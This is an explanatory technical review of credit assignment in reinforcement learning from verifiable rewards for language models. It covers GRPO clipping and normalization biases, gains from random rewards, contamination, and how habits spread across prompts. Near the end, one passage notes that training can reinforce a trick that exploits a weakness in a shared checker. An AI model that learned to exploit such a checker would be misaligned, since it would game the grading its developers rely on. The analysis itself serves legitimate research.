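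Tokens that became more likely had a higher value than tokens that became less likely, in both successful and failed rollouts. The gap was largest among the roughly 40% of tokens where the model was least certain. It grew when the researchers increased the batch size from 16 to 96 or the rollouts per question from 1 to 8. It shrank, and sometimes became negative, when nearly all rollouts failed or nearly all succeeded.

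The selection is real but weak, since the gap is only a few thousandths. With a success rate near 50%, the estimate for a single token has a standard error of about 0.04, so a difference this small is visible only in an average over thousands of tokens.

Measuring probability changes on the rollouts used for training is also a problem, because the changes include the own-advantage term, which raises the probability of a successful rollout's tokens regardless of what they contributed. Tokens in successes also have slightly higher true advantages on average, because good choices make success more likely. Together, these effects could produce a value gap without any coupling. Comparing tokens separately within successes and within failures rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but measuring the changes on fresh rollouts would be a cleaner test.

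The ordinary policy gradient already pushes each token, on average, in proportion to its true advantage, so even a clean value gap wouldn't show that cancellation is a separate mechanism of credit assignment. More rollouts should make that push more accurate, and very rare or very common successes should make it noisier, as Cheng and colleagues found. Their hypothesis is best understood as describing how the policy gradient works within a batch.

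### Keeping successes and failures together

*DaGRPO* (2025) starts from nearly the same algebra and reaches a less favourable conclusion. It describes the opposing pushes on shared tokens as a tug-of-war that makes training oscillate. But pushes within a single update add together, so equal and opposite pushes on a token cancel. Training can oscillate when it applies them in different steps.

The algebra in *DaGRPO* reveals a problem with GRPO's practice of dividing by response length. Suppose a token appears in a 500-token success with an advantage of +1 and in a 1,000-token failure with an advantage of −1. Its weights are +0.002 and −0.001, so the token gets a net positive push only because the success was shorter.

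Training software often splits a batch into mini-batches by token count, so a question's successful and failed rollouts can end up in different updates. Cheng and colleagues tested two remedies. Question-preserving batching keeps all the rollouts for a question together. Reward-balanced batching delays each update until successes and failures each make up a minimum share of it, set at 50% for two models and 25% for the third. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

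| Model | Standard | Question-preserving | Reward-balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain came from the model whose standard training run collapsed, so much of that gain probably reflects more stable training. On AIME 2025, both Qwen3 models did slightly worse with the two remedies combined than with neither. Reward balancing also discards some rollouts, and the standard runs did not filter out groups with uniform rewards, so better data selection may explain part of the benefit. The researchers also tried putting successes and failures in separate mini-batches, and performance fell substantially. This supports keeping them together, although alternating between updates that only reinforce and updates that only suppress could destabilize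 training for other reasons.

### Training on successes alone

If contrast between successes and failures filters out common tokens, training on successes alone should reinforce more boilerplate. Cheng and colleagues compared training on successes alone with the full GRPO update, using the same batch and starting model. With successes alone, symbols, determiners and other template tokens accounted for most of the increase in log-probability. With the full update, nouns, verbs and conjunctions that link steps of reasoning accounted for a larger share.

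This comparison also measures changes on the training batch, which don't show whether boilerplate becomes more likely in new answers. Training on a text makes that text more likely, including its boilerplate, and a success-only update has no failures to offset the increase. REINFORCE without a baseline also trains only on successes, but its expected gradient is the same as with a baseline.

For a choice that doesn't affect success, leaving out the baseline multiplies the variance of the push by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate on that question. The variance is almost unchanged at a success rate of 2%, doubles at 50% and is ten times as large at 90%. Success-only training should therefore do the most harm on easy questions, which also supply most of the successes.

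A result from *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, fits this prediction. The paper used RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, and collected new rollouts after every update to keep training on-policy. RAFT scored 51.2 when it used all the correct answers and 67.2 when it used at most five per question. *Aletheia* attributes the lower score to overfitting on easy examples. RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping, scored 60.4.

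In comparisons with RAFT++, GRPO, which also trains on negative examples, tends to do better in the long run. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), RAFT++ learned faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) found that RAFT++ did worse than GRPO at training agents to use websites. In one of its comparisons, the entropy of the model's choices fell from 0.057 to 0.010 under RAFT++ and settled near 0.025 under GRPO. Extra noise could cause such a loss of variety, since random drift tends to make a model favour some choices over others. But *AsyncWebRL* didn't isolate the effect of the negative examples from other differences between the methods.

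### Few token choices change

The effect of a whole training run is easier to interpret than that of a single update. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by RLVR. Using text that each trained model had written for AIME 2024 problems, the paper measured how much that model's next-token distribution differed from the base model's at every position. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distributions at many more positions.

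Meng and colleagues then swapped tokens between models. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the token wherever their distributions differed substantially. In the other, the models switched roles. The table shows how many tokens per answer had to be changed to gain or lose roughly all of the improvement that training produced on AIME 2024.

| Training recipe | Main writer | Tokens changed | Share of answer | Accuracy |
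|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. If two models agree almost everywhere, replacing one's choices wherever they disagree nearly reproduces the other. The informative finding is how few replacements are needed. The experiment shows that the changed choices together account for the improvement, but it doesn't separate the decisive ones from chance changes in wording.

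Training barely changes the probability of tokens the model is already almost certain of, whatever their advantage, so the small number of changes doesn't prove that training assigned credit precisely. Still, DAPO overturned some of the base model's confident predictions as well as uncertain ones.

Most changes favoured tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At positions with large differences, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%. The identity of a word was a poor predictor of where changes occurred. For example, "the" was among the most frequent words at strongly changed positions, but most of its occurrences had barely changed.

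### Does the gradient have only two directions?

Mishra and colleagues claim that GRPO's gradient has an effective rank of about 2 whatever the group size, and that this limits what a model can learn about individual steps. They trained Nemotron-4B on school arithmetic with groups of 2, 4 and 8. Every 50 steps, for selected layers, they stacked the gradient contributions of a group's rollouts as the rows of a matrix and calculated

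$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure the size of the matrix along perpendicular directions. The formula gives $n$ for $n$ equally strong directions.

A value near 2 means that the rollouts' contributions to an update are similar. Training can still move the model in more than two directions, because other questions and later updates can contribute different ones. For groups of two, the result is almost uninformative, since two rows can't have a rank above 2.

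Mishra and colleagues attribute the low rank to advantages summing to zero, but this restricts only the advantages, and eight different score vectors can still point in eight directions. They also suggest that rollouts for the same question have similar score vectors, which is more plausible, though they offer it as a hypothesis. Unequal advantages also lower the effective rank. With seven successes and one failure, eight perpendicular score vectors of equal length give an effective rank of only 3.5. Larger groups still learned faster in their experiments, so the extra rollouts improved the update even if they added few directions.

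The total change over a training run is a different quantity. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. Yet *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the total change had nearly full rank, even though it often left more than 70% of parameters untouched.

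These findings are compatible, because the direction that matters most for reasoning can be a small part of the total change. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) removed all but the strongest direction every 10 steps while training on number puzzles. Training reward was clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only marginally lower. This would be expected if useful updates build up in a consistent direction while quirks of the training questions scatter over many others. However, the other directions weren't just noise, since removing them after training lowered scores for general knowledge, instruction following and safety for most of the models in a separate comparison.

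### How habits reach other prompts

The coupling term applies across different questions as well as across attempts at the same one. It depends on a token's advantage and its similarity to other tokens, not on whether a habit would be useful elsewhere. An update can therefore spread an accidental habit in the same way as a good strategy.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single problem, and the gains spread to other problems. The model's accuracy on a 500-question mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as it did after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Its performance improved across areas of mathematics, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 30.2% to 33.4%.

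Some of what spread was better formatting, which Wang and colleagues say accounts for a large part of the gain from both small and full training sets. The model also already had much of the ability it needed. Another problem that worked well as the only training example asks for a wind speed, given the pressure on a sail. Before any training on it, the model usually solved everything but the last step. Transfer also occurs outside mathematics. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a 3-billion-parameter model on logic tasks improved its results on graph problems by 9.1% and on pattern-based cognition tasks by 13.3%.

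OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's unwanted habit of using metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers with these words higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

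A shared change in logits would produce equal proportional growth. Adding the same amount to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by about the same factor in every context, whether it started at 1% or 0.01%. Shared parameters probably weren't the only cause, because OpenAI also found many of these words in the model-written text it used for later supervised fine-tuning.

A habit learned on one prompt doesn't always spread to others. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, Wang and colleagues' model was mixing correct calculations with unintelligible text in several languages, but its answers to test questions remained readable and accurate. This is consistent with the coupling formula, in which an update on one prompt has little effect in contexts that the model represents differently. When a habit does spread, training on other prompts counteracts it only if it lowers the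 reward there, and mentioning a goblin in an otherwise correct answer usually doesn't.

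## What random rewards show about bias in the update

Random rewards provide a clean test for bias in the update. Suppose a coin flip gives each response a reward of 0 or 1, regardless of what the model writes. Every policy then earns 0.5 on average, so the true gradient is zero and no token should be reinforced. A single run can still drift by chance, but if many runs change in the same way, the cause must be the algorithm, a lopsided effect of the noise, or the way researchers measure the result.

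Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that GRPO's gradient without clipping averages zero when the rewards are coin flips. Reversing every flip in a group gives an equally likely outcome and changes the sign of every advantage, so the two gradients cancel for any fixed set of answers. They still cancel when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation or by the number of tokens. Those divisions can distort training only when rewards depend on the answers, so an experiment with random rewards can't detect the distortion.

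### A large gain from coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO with random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The share of answers in which the model wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, also rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to clipping, which they argue amplifies habits the model already has. Spurious rewards that improved Qwen models often produced no gain for Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

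Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same Qwen model. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which uses regression to fit differences in reward. Accuracy changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They attribute these changes to heuristics such as clipping and normalization. However, normalization alone can't bias the average update when rewards are random, and opposite results from different seeds look more like noise than bias.

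The paper's simpler experiment is better evidence of bias. A policy chose between two options with the same expected reward. Training with GRPO made the policy favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while training with REINFORCE did not.

### How clipping breaks the cancellation

Clipping has an effect only if the model has changed since it generated the rollouts. Suppose the model chooses A 85% of the time and B 15%, and a developer splits a batch into two mini-batches and assigns each rollout an advantage of +1 or −1 by coin flip. The first update is as likely to raise B's logit as to lower it. If it changes the gap between the two logits by 0.35, B's probability becomes either 20% or 11%.

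With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping takes effect when B's probability leaves the 12% to 18% range. A's range is 68% to 102%, so A's updates still cancel. The table gives the average push from the second mini-batch.

| B's probability after the first update | Ratio for B | Updates that clipping removes | Average push on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 | B with a positive advantage | −0.080 |
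| 11% | 0.74 | B with a negative advantage | +0.049 |

Without clipping, the push on B would be zero in both cases. With clipping, B is pushed back toward 15% in both cases, but more strongly when it has risen. The size of the push is $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)$, where $p$ is B's current probability, and this is larger at 20% than at 11%. The average push on B is about −0.015, so A tends to gain even though it earns no more reward than B. If both options had started at 50%, the two pushes would be equal in size.

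*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, at positions where one token dominates, the upper limit on the ratio makes the policy more concentrated and the lower limit makes it more varied. In the paper's experiments with both limits set at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect. Dominant tokens are common in language models. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top token a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions. When training started from random weights, which give nearly uniform predictions, random rewards left the entropy roughly constant.

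Random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, so this bias isn't specific to Qwen. It improves accuracy only if the habits it strengthens happen to be good.

The bias also matters when rewards are correct. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with and without the upper limit. Removing the limit raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, averaged over four tests. The model's average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. This suggests that clipping had been suppressing less common approaches that sometimes worked.

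### Is clipping necessary for the gains?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Entropy fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones, so the gains didn't require a more concentrated policy either. Mao and colleagues also observed gains in runs where no token's ratio left the clipping range.

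Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that clipping is too weak to matter. It never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But that ratio compares typical sizes in a single update. Under random rewards the ordinary part averages zero, so its total over $n$ updates grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, while the total of a consistent correction grows with $n$. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total would catch up after about 300 updates, given a 17-fold difference in size. The unclipped runs are therefore stronger evidence. They show that something other than clipping can raise the score, though clipping may still contribute in other runs.

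The gains without clipping are also hard to reconcile with the flat RLOO results of Oertell and colleagues, since both methods have an average gradient of zero under random rewards. Differences in prompts, step sizes or evaluation could explain the discrepancy, but neither experiment tests their effects separately.

### Memorized problems and a misleading starting point

Test problems may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

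Part of the gain also came from starting with a chat template, which surrounds the question with conversation markers and makes Qwen's base models do much worse. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it back to the accuracy it already had without the template. To that extent, training had adapted the model to the format rather than improved its mathematics.

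To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic expressions. For expressions of 5 steps and of 10 steps, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 and tested it on 300. Because the answers are often long decimals, the reward measured how close the model's answer was to the correct one, from 0 to 1. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most marginal gains, which faded as the problems became longer. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

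Contamination can explain why the score depends on the model and the test, but random rewards don't depend on which answers the model has memorized. Wu and colleagues therefore combine contamination with clipping. A token with a probability of 85% can't reach its upper limit of 102%, so clipping can only favour it, and only after its probability has fallen below 68%. Until then, rewarded and unrewarded updates cancel. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

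But memorized answers can't explain every gain. Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and held out 200 for testing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 checkpoint from early in the final stage of pretraining, when developers switch to more selective data. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs with random rewards. The model had seen similar problems, but it is unlikely to have memorized these answers. RandomCalculation may leave less room for this kind of improvement, since changing how a model answers does little to make a long decimal calculation more accurate.

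### Model strength and lucky runs

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, they calculate that random rewards cost the correct ones, on average,

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in total advantage, compared with correct rewards. With 16 rollouts the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 0.94 when 15 are. They support this with experiments on past AIME problems, where QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved early in training, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B wandered without clear progress. The improved Llama also gained on MATH-500, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen.

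The formula doesn't explain why a model would improve, though. It also gives a loss of 0.94 when only one rollout is correct, so a very weak model should do as well as a very strong one. The formula measures what a model loses compared with training on correct rewards. Compared with no training, random rewards give correct answers zero push on average, at every level of accuracy.

Mao and colleagues tested the model's role separately from the quality of its answers by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical coin flips. One checkpoint was from the end of the main pretraining stage and the other was from early in the final stage. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over 16 runs.

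| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the number of wrong answers that happen to earn a reward can't be the whole explanation. Another experiment, by Mao and colleagues, suggests that the model's habits matter. They replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and the required answer format. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompts that kept the instruction contained no problem to solve, so training probably changed how the model responds to the instruction. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more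 reliably.

Noise can raise average accuracy even if it has no preferred direction. Suppose a useful habit has a probability of 15%, and random updates raise its logit by 1 in half the runs and lower it by 1 in the other half. The probability becomes 32% or 6%, which averages 19%. A habit that started at 85% would instead fall to an average of 81%. Mao and colleagues give the general form of this effect for a smooth measure of behaviour $f$:

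$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta f] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f \; C\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is the covariance of the gradient. The curvature of $f$ determines whether the change is positive or negative.

Their results vary as widely as this explanation predicts. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while an unlucky run could lose at most its starting 13.5 points. Across twelve checkpoints from the final pretraining stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three. Other parts of the training procedure could still push the policy consistently in one direction. The Adam optimizer rescales gradients and carries momentum from earlier steps, so its average step need not be zero even if the average gradient is. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement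 Learning* (2026) shows that this momentum can also carry a policy past the clipping limits. Mao and colleagues' random-reward runs also included a loss term that their correct-reward runs did not, and its average may not be zero either.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the cause of the random-reward gains an open question and note that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. A mixture of causes seems most likely. Format and memorization may have inflated the MATH-500 result, while clipping and noise may have changed which existing behaviors the model uses.

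### Dividing by length penalizes useful checks

GRPO's original formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token in a 2,000-token rollout gets half the credit or penalty of a token in a 1,000-token rollout with the same advantage.

Because of this, training can make a useful strategy less likely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that method A succeeds 80% of the time and the baseline is 0.5. After choosing A, the model checks its work half the time. Checking raises the success rate from 75% to 85% but lengthens the rollout from 1,000 tokens to 2,000.

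| After method A | Average advantage | Advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| With a check | +0.35 | +0.175 |
| Without a check | +0.25 | +0.25 |

After division by length, skipping the check gets more credit, so training makes checking less likely even though it adds 10 points to the success rate. In an attempt that is likely to fail, training favours the longer option instead. If the average advantage after method B is −0.3, a digression that doubles the length without affecting success reduces the penalty to −0.15 per 1,000 tokens.

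Dr. GRPO avoids both effects by not dividing by each rollout's length. Mao and colleagues' code divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in a group has the same divisor. This largely removes the preference when groups are large.

### Dividing by the standard deviation changes which questions count

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to both very easy and very hard questions. Under the earlier formula for very large groups, questions with success rates of 2% and 98% each get a weight of about 7.1, while a question with a 50% success rate gets a weight of 2.

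Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 98% and half have 50%. A habit that raises accuracy by 1 point on the easy questions and lowers it by 2 points on the others reduces average accuracy by half a point. GRPO still reinforces the habit, because the weighted total is $7.1 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 = +3.1$. In groups of eight, the weights differ much less and GRPO would correctly discourage the habit, so sampling more rollouts per question makes this distortion worse.

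Gupta and Joshi also report that GRPO's advantages are too small on hard questions and too large on easy ones. This is true of the groups that produce an update. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, any group of eight with a success has an average reward of at least 0.125. Before division by the standard deviation, that success gets an advantage of at most 0.875, instead of the 0.98 it would get if the baseline were the true solve rate. Averaged over all groups, including those with no update, the only effect left is a factor of 7/8, which comes from including each rollout in its own baseline. This factor is the same at every difficulty, so the bias doesn't by itself favour easy questions.

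### Which biases remain with unlimited rollouts

Larger batches and more updates affect clipping bias differently. With random rewards and an enormous batch, the first update would be almost zero, so the ratios would stay near 1 and nothing would be clipped. The lopsided effect of noise on rare habits would also disappear. But if a developer uses the extra rollouts for more updates of ordinary size, both effects can accumulate. With correct rewards, clipping bias can persist even in enormous batches, because useful updates also move the ratios. Making one update per batch avoids clipping bias, provided the software that generates text and the software that trains the model assign the same probabilities.

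Dividing by length biases the update at any batch size. It can reinforce padding that doesn't improve success and suppress a helpful check. Dividing by the standard deviation also biases the update at any batch size, but it can't reinforce a token that has no effect on any question. It can only trade success on some questions for success on others. More rollouts wouldn't correct for contamination or a badly chosen starting point either, since these distort the measured gain rather than the update.

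## When rewarding outcomes strengthens planning strategies

Outcome rewards can strengthen a general planning strategy or a trick that works only on the training questions. The argument for expecting planning has four premises:

1. Planning raises the chance of success on many kinds of task.
2. The model already plans in some of its rollouts.
3. The same parameters produce planning on different tasks.
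4. The accidental features of successful rollouts differ from task to task.

If all four conditions hold, training reinforces planning on every kind of task, but not accidental quirks. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task in equal shares, and checking raises the success rate on each by 5 percentage points. A quirk of wording that the model uses just as often, but that raises the success rate by 5 points on only one kind of task, gets a hundredth of the average reinforcement that checking gets. A quirk that raises the success rate by 5 points on half the tasks and lowers it by 5 points on the other half gets no reinforcement on average.

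The argument works without identifying which tokens contain the planning, but only if every premise is true of the particular model being trained, and any of them can be false.

### A good step can lower the chance of success

Planning helps only if the model can carry out the plan. Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time. When it checks its work, it keeps 90% of its right answers and corrects 5% of its wrong ones. Its success rate with checking is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.56$, so checking has a negative true advantage and training makes it rarer. If the model kept 95% of its right answers and corrected 30% of its wrong ones, its success rate would be 0.69, and training would reinforce checking.

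Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, build a theory around this dependence. In their model, an answer consists of $S$ steps, and at each step the language model picks one skill from a fixed set. Each skill produces one definite token. Training changes only how often the model picks each skill at each step. The task-advantage ratio of skill $j$ at step $s$ is

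$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{skill } j \text{ at step } s)}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{any other skill at step } s)}$$

On average, an update makes the skill more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Barzilai and colleagues train only on successes, sampling until they find one. Apart from constants, the expected change in the skill's logit is

$$P(j \mid \text{success})\,\big(1-P(j)\big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{s,j}}\Big) = \frac{P(j)\,\big[P(\text{success} \mid j) - P(\text{success})\big]}{P(\text{success})}$$

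The right-hand side, which follows from Bayes' rule, is the skill's probability times its advantage, divided by the overall success rate. The ratio is therefore another way to write the average push that any policy-gradient method gives. The theory adds an account of the cumulative effect of these pushes over a whole training run.

The convergence result assumes that the correct skill at every step has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ and every other skill has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for every model that picks each correct skill at least as often. Then, with high probability, training reaches a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ after a number of updates proportional to

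$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\,\frac{S^2 \log(S/m)}{m^2}, \qquad m = \min(\varepsilon, p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is the lowest initial probability of any correct skill. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the bound. If $p_0$ is the smaller of the two values in $m$, lowering it from 10% to 1% raises the bound more than a hundredfold.

The bound is on the number of updates, so it excludes the failed attempts between successes. Suppose each wrong step halves the chance of success, regardless of the other steps. The ratio for a correct step is then 2 at any length, a strong signal. But if the model chooses correctly half the time at each step, a 20-step answer succeeds with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so each success takes about 315 attempts on average.

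The signal can also vanish. In a parity problem, the answer is the product of a hidden subset of bits, each +1 or −1. A model that picks the wrong subset is still right half the time, so getting some of the steps right does not raise its average reward. If the model starts by choosing at random, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$ for $d$ bits, or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits. Barzilai and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem in ordinary reasoning tasks, because a mostly correct solution is usually more likely to reach the right answer than a mostly wrong one.

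They also construct a case in which a weak model learns the wrong thing. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt but accepts 2, 2 only after the prompt 1, so always writing 2, 2 succeeds half the time. The table shows how the value of a correct first digit depends on how often the model writes 1.

| Chance of writing 1 at each step | Success after a first digit of 1 | Success after a first digit of 2 | Task-advantage ratio |
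|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 |

A correct first digit helps only if the model follows it with another 1. A model that writes 1 with 20% probability usually doesn't, so training makes 1 less likely, which makes a correct first digit even less useful. The success rate settles at 50% if the initial probability of writing 1 is below one third and reaches 100% if it is above. The proof lets the batch size go to infinity, so more rollouts can't keep the weaker model from settling at 50%.

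The trap arises partly because the simplified model chooses based only on position, not on the text. A real language model could read the prompt, and after the prompt 2, only answers starting with 1 ever succeed. Still, the credit for a good first step depends on how the current model continues from it, as in Sullivan and Koller's experiment with left-or-right choices.

### Rare strategies

Outcome rewards can't reinforce a strategy the model never samples, and on average they reinforce a rare one only slightly. In *How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) show that a rare strategy can still become dominant quickly. They trained small transformers to find the product of 50 bits. A quarter of the training texts included the running products one by one, and the rest gave only the answer. After this training, the model's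 most likely response was a direct answer, which was right about half the time. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% within a few updates, and the typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

A model that copies the mixture writes the long form 25% of the time and is nearly always right when it does, while its short answers are right half the time. The long form therefore makes up $0.25/(0.25+0.375) = 40\%$ of its successes. If each round of training makes the model use the long form as often as it appeared among the previous round's successes, the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. The odds of a long answer double each round because long answers are right about twice as often as short ones, so even a long form that starts at one in a thousand answers would pass 50% after ten rounds.

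Long answers have to be correct before rewards can reinforce them. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning too early in the first stage, answers could become longer without the model learning to solve the task.

The model has to sample a working plan before training can reward it, and this is easier when tasks range in difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that can already perform each single operation and must learn to chain them. Training only on long chains gives an exponentially small gradient at the start. With a mixture of lengths, the model learns the short chains first, and can then solve slightly longer ones often enough to learn from them. Progress is steady if each length is a modest multiple of the one before, but large gaps produce long plateaus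 followed by sudden jumps. The same pattern appeared in models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths. On this account, the model at first needs to sample a working plan only on the easiest tasks.

The proof also assumes that applying the operations in a wrong order almost never gives the right final state, so a success is strong evidence that the model followed the intended steps. This assumption doesn't hold for many real questions, including multiple-choice questions and those with small whole-number answers.

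### Shared parameters can spread harm

When tasks share parameters, training on one can transfer a useful strategy to another, but it can also worsen performance there. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) measured this harm in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates how many problems the model can solve at all. As they trained a mathematics model, pass@1 rose, but pass@256 fell below its value before training after about 300 steps.

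Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to about 45%. With 256 attempts, the chance of solving the second problem falls from 99.4% to 23%, so average pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 61%.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to interference between problems. They collected correct solutions that the untrained model had written and tracked their probability during training. The probability fell, and the largest gains were often on problems that the model had already solved. They describe the result as winner-take-all, meaning that the model applies approaches that suit those problems to others where they don't work.

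Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of the old solutions occurred alongside larger losses in pass@128. This is better evidence of harm than the drops alone, since the model may have found new solutions. The proposed remedy trains only on problems that the model rarely solves, while keeping its behaviour on the rest close to what it was before, and it improved pass@k. This suggests that the narrowing depends on the choice of training problems and that outcome rewards don't necessarily cause it.

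### Accidents that don't cancel

Some incidental features vary little between tasks. If every question requires the answer in a box, using the box gets credit on all of them. Mentions of goblins spread in OpenAI's models because the reward favoured them in most of the datasets OpenAI checked.

A quirk can also survive if it helps on only some tasks, because the model can distinguish between kinds of task. In the example with 100 kinds of task, suppose a quirk helps on half of them and hurts on the other half. On average, training doesn't strengthen the quirk through a parameter that affects all tasks, but it does through any parameter that affects only the tasks where the quirk helps. A varied training set therefore restricts where the model uses the quirk but doesn't necessarily remove it.

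Training on varied tasks offers even less protection against a trick that works on all of them, such as exploiting a weakness in a shared checker. Adding more kinds of task would give more credit to the trick, just as it would to planning.

### Signs of planning during training

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in the text that models write during training. They took all phrases of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions and used a language model to group phrases with similar meanings. They then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They classified tokens inside these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as planning tokens and all other tokens, including calculations and formatting, as execution tokens.

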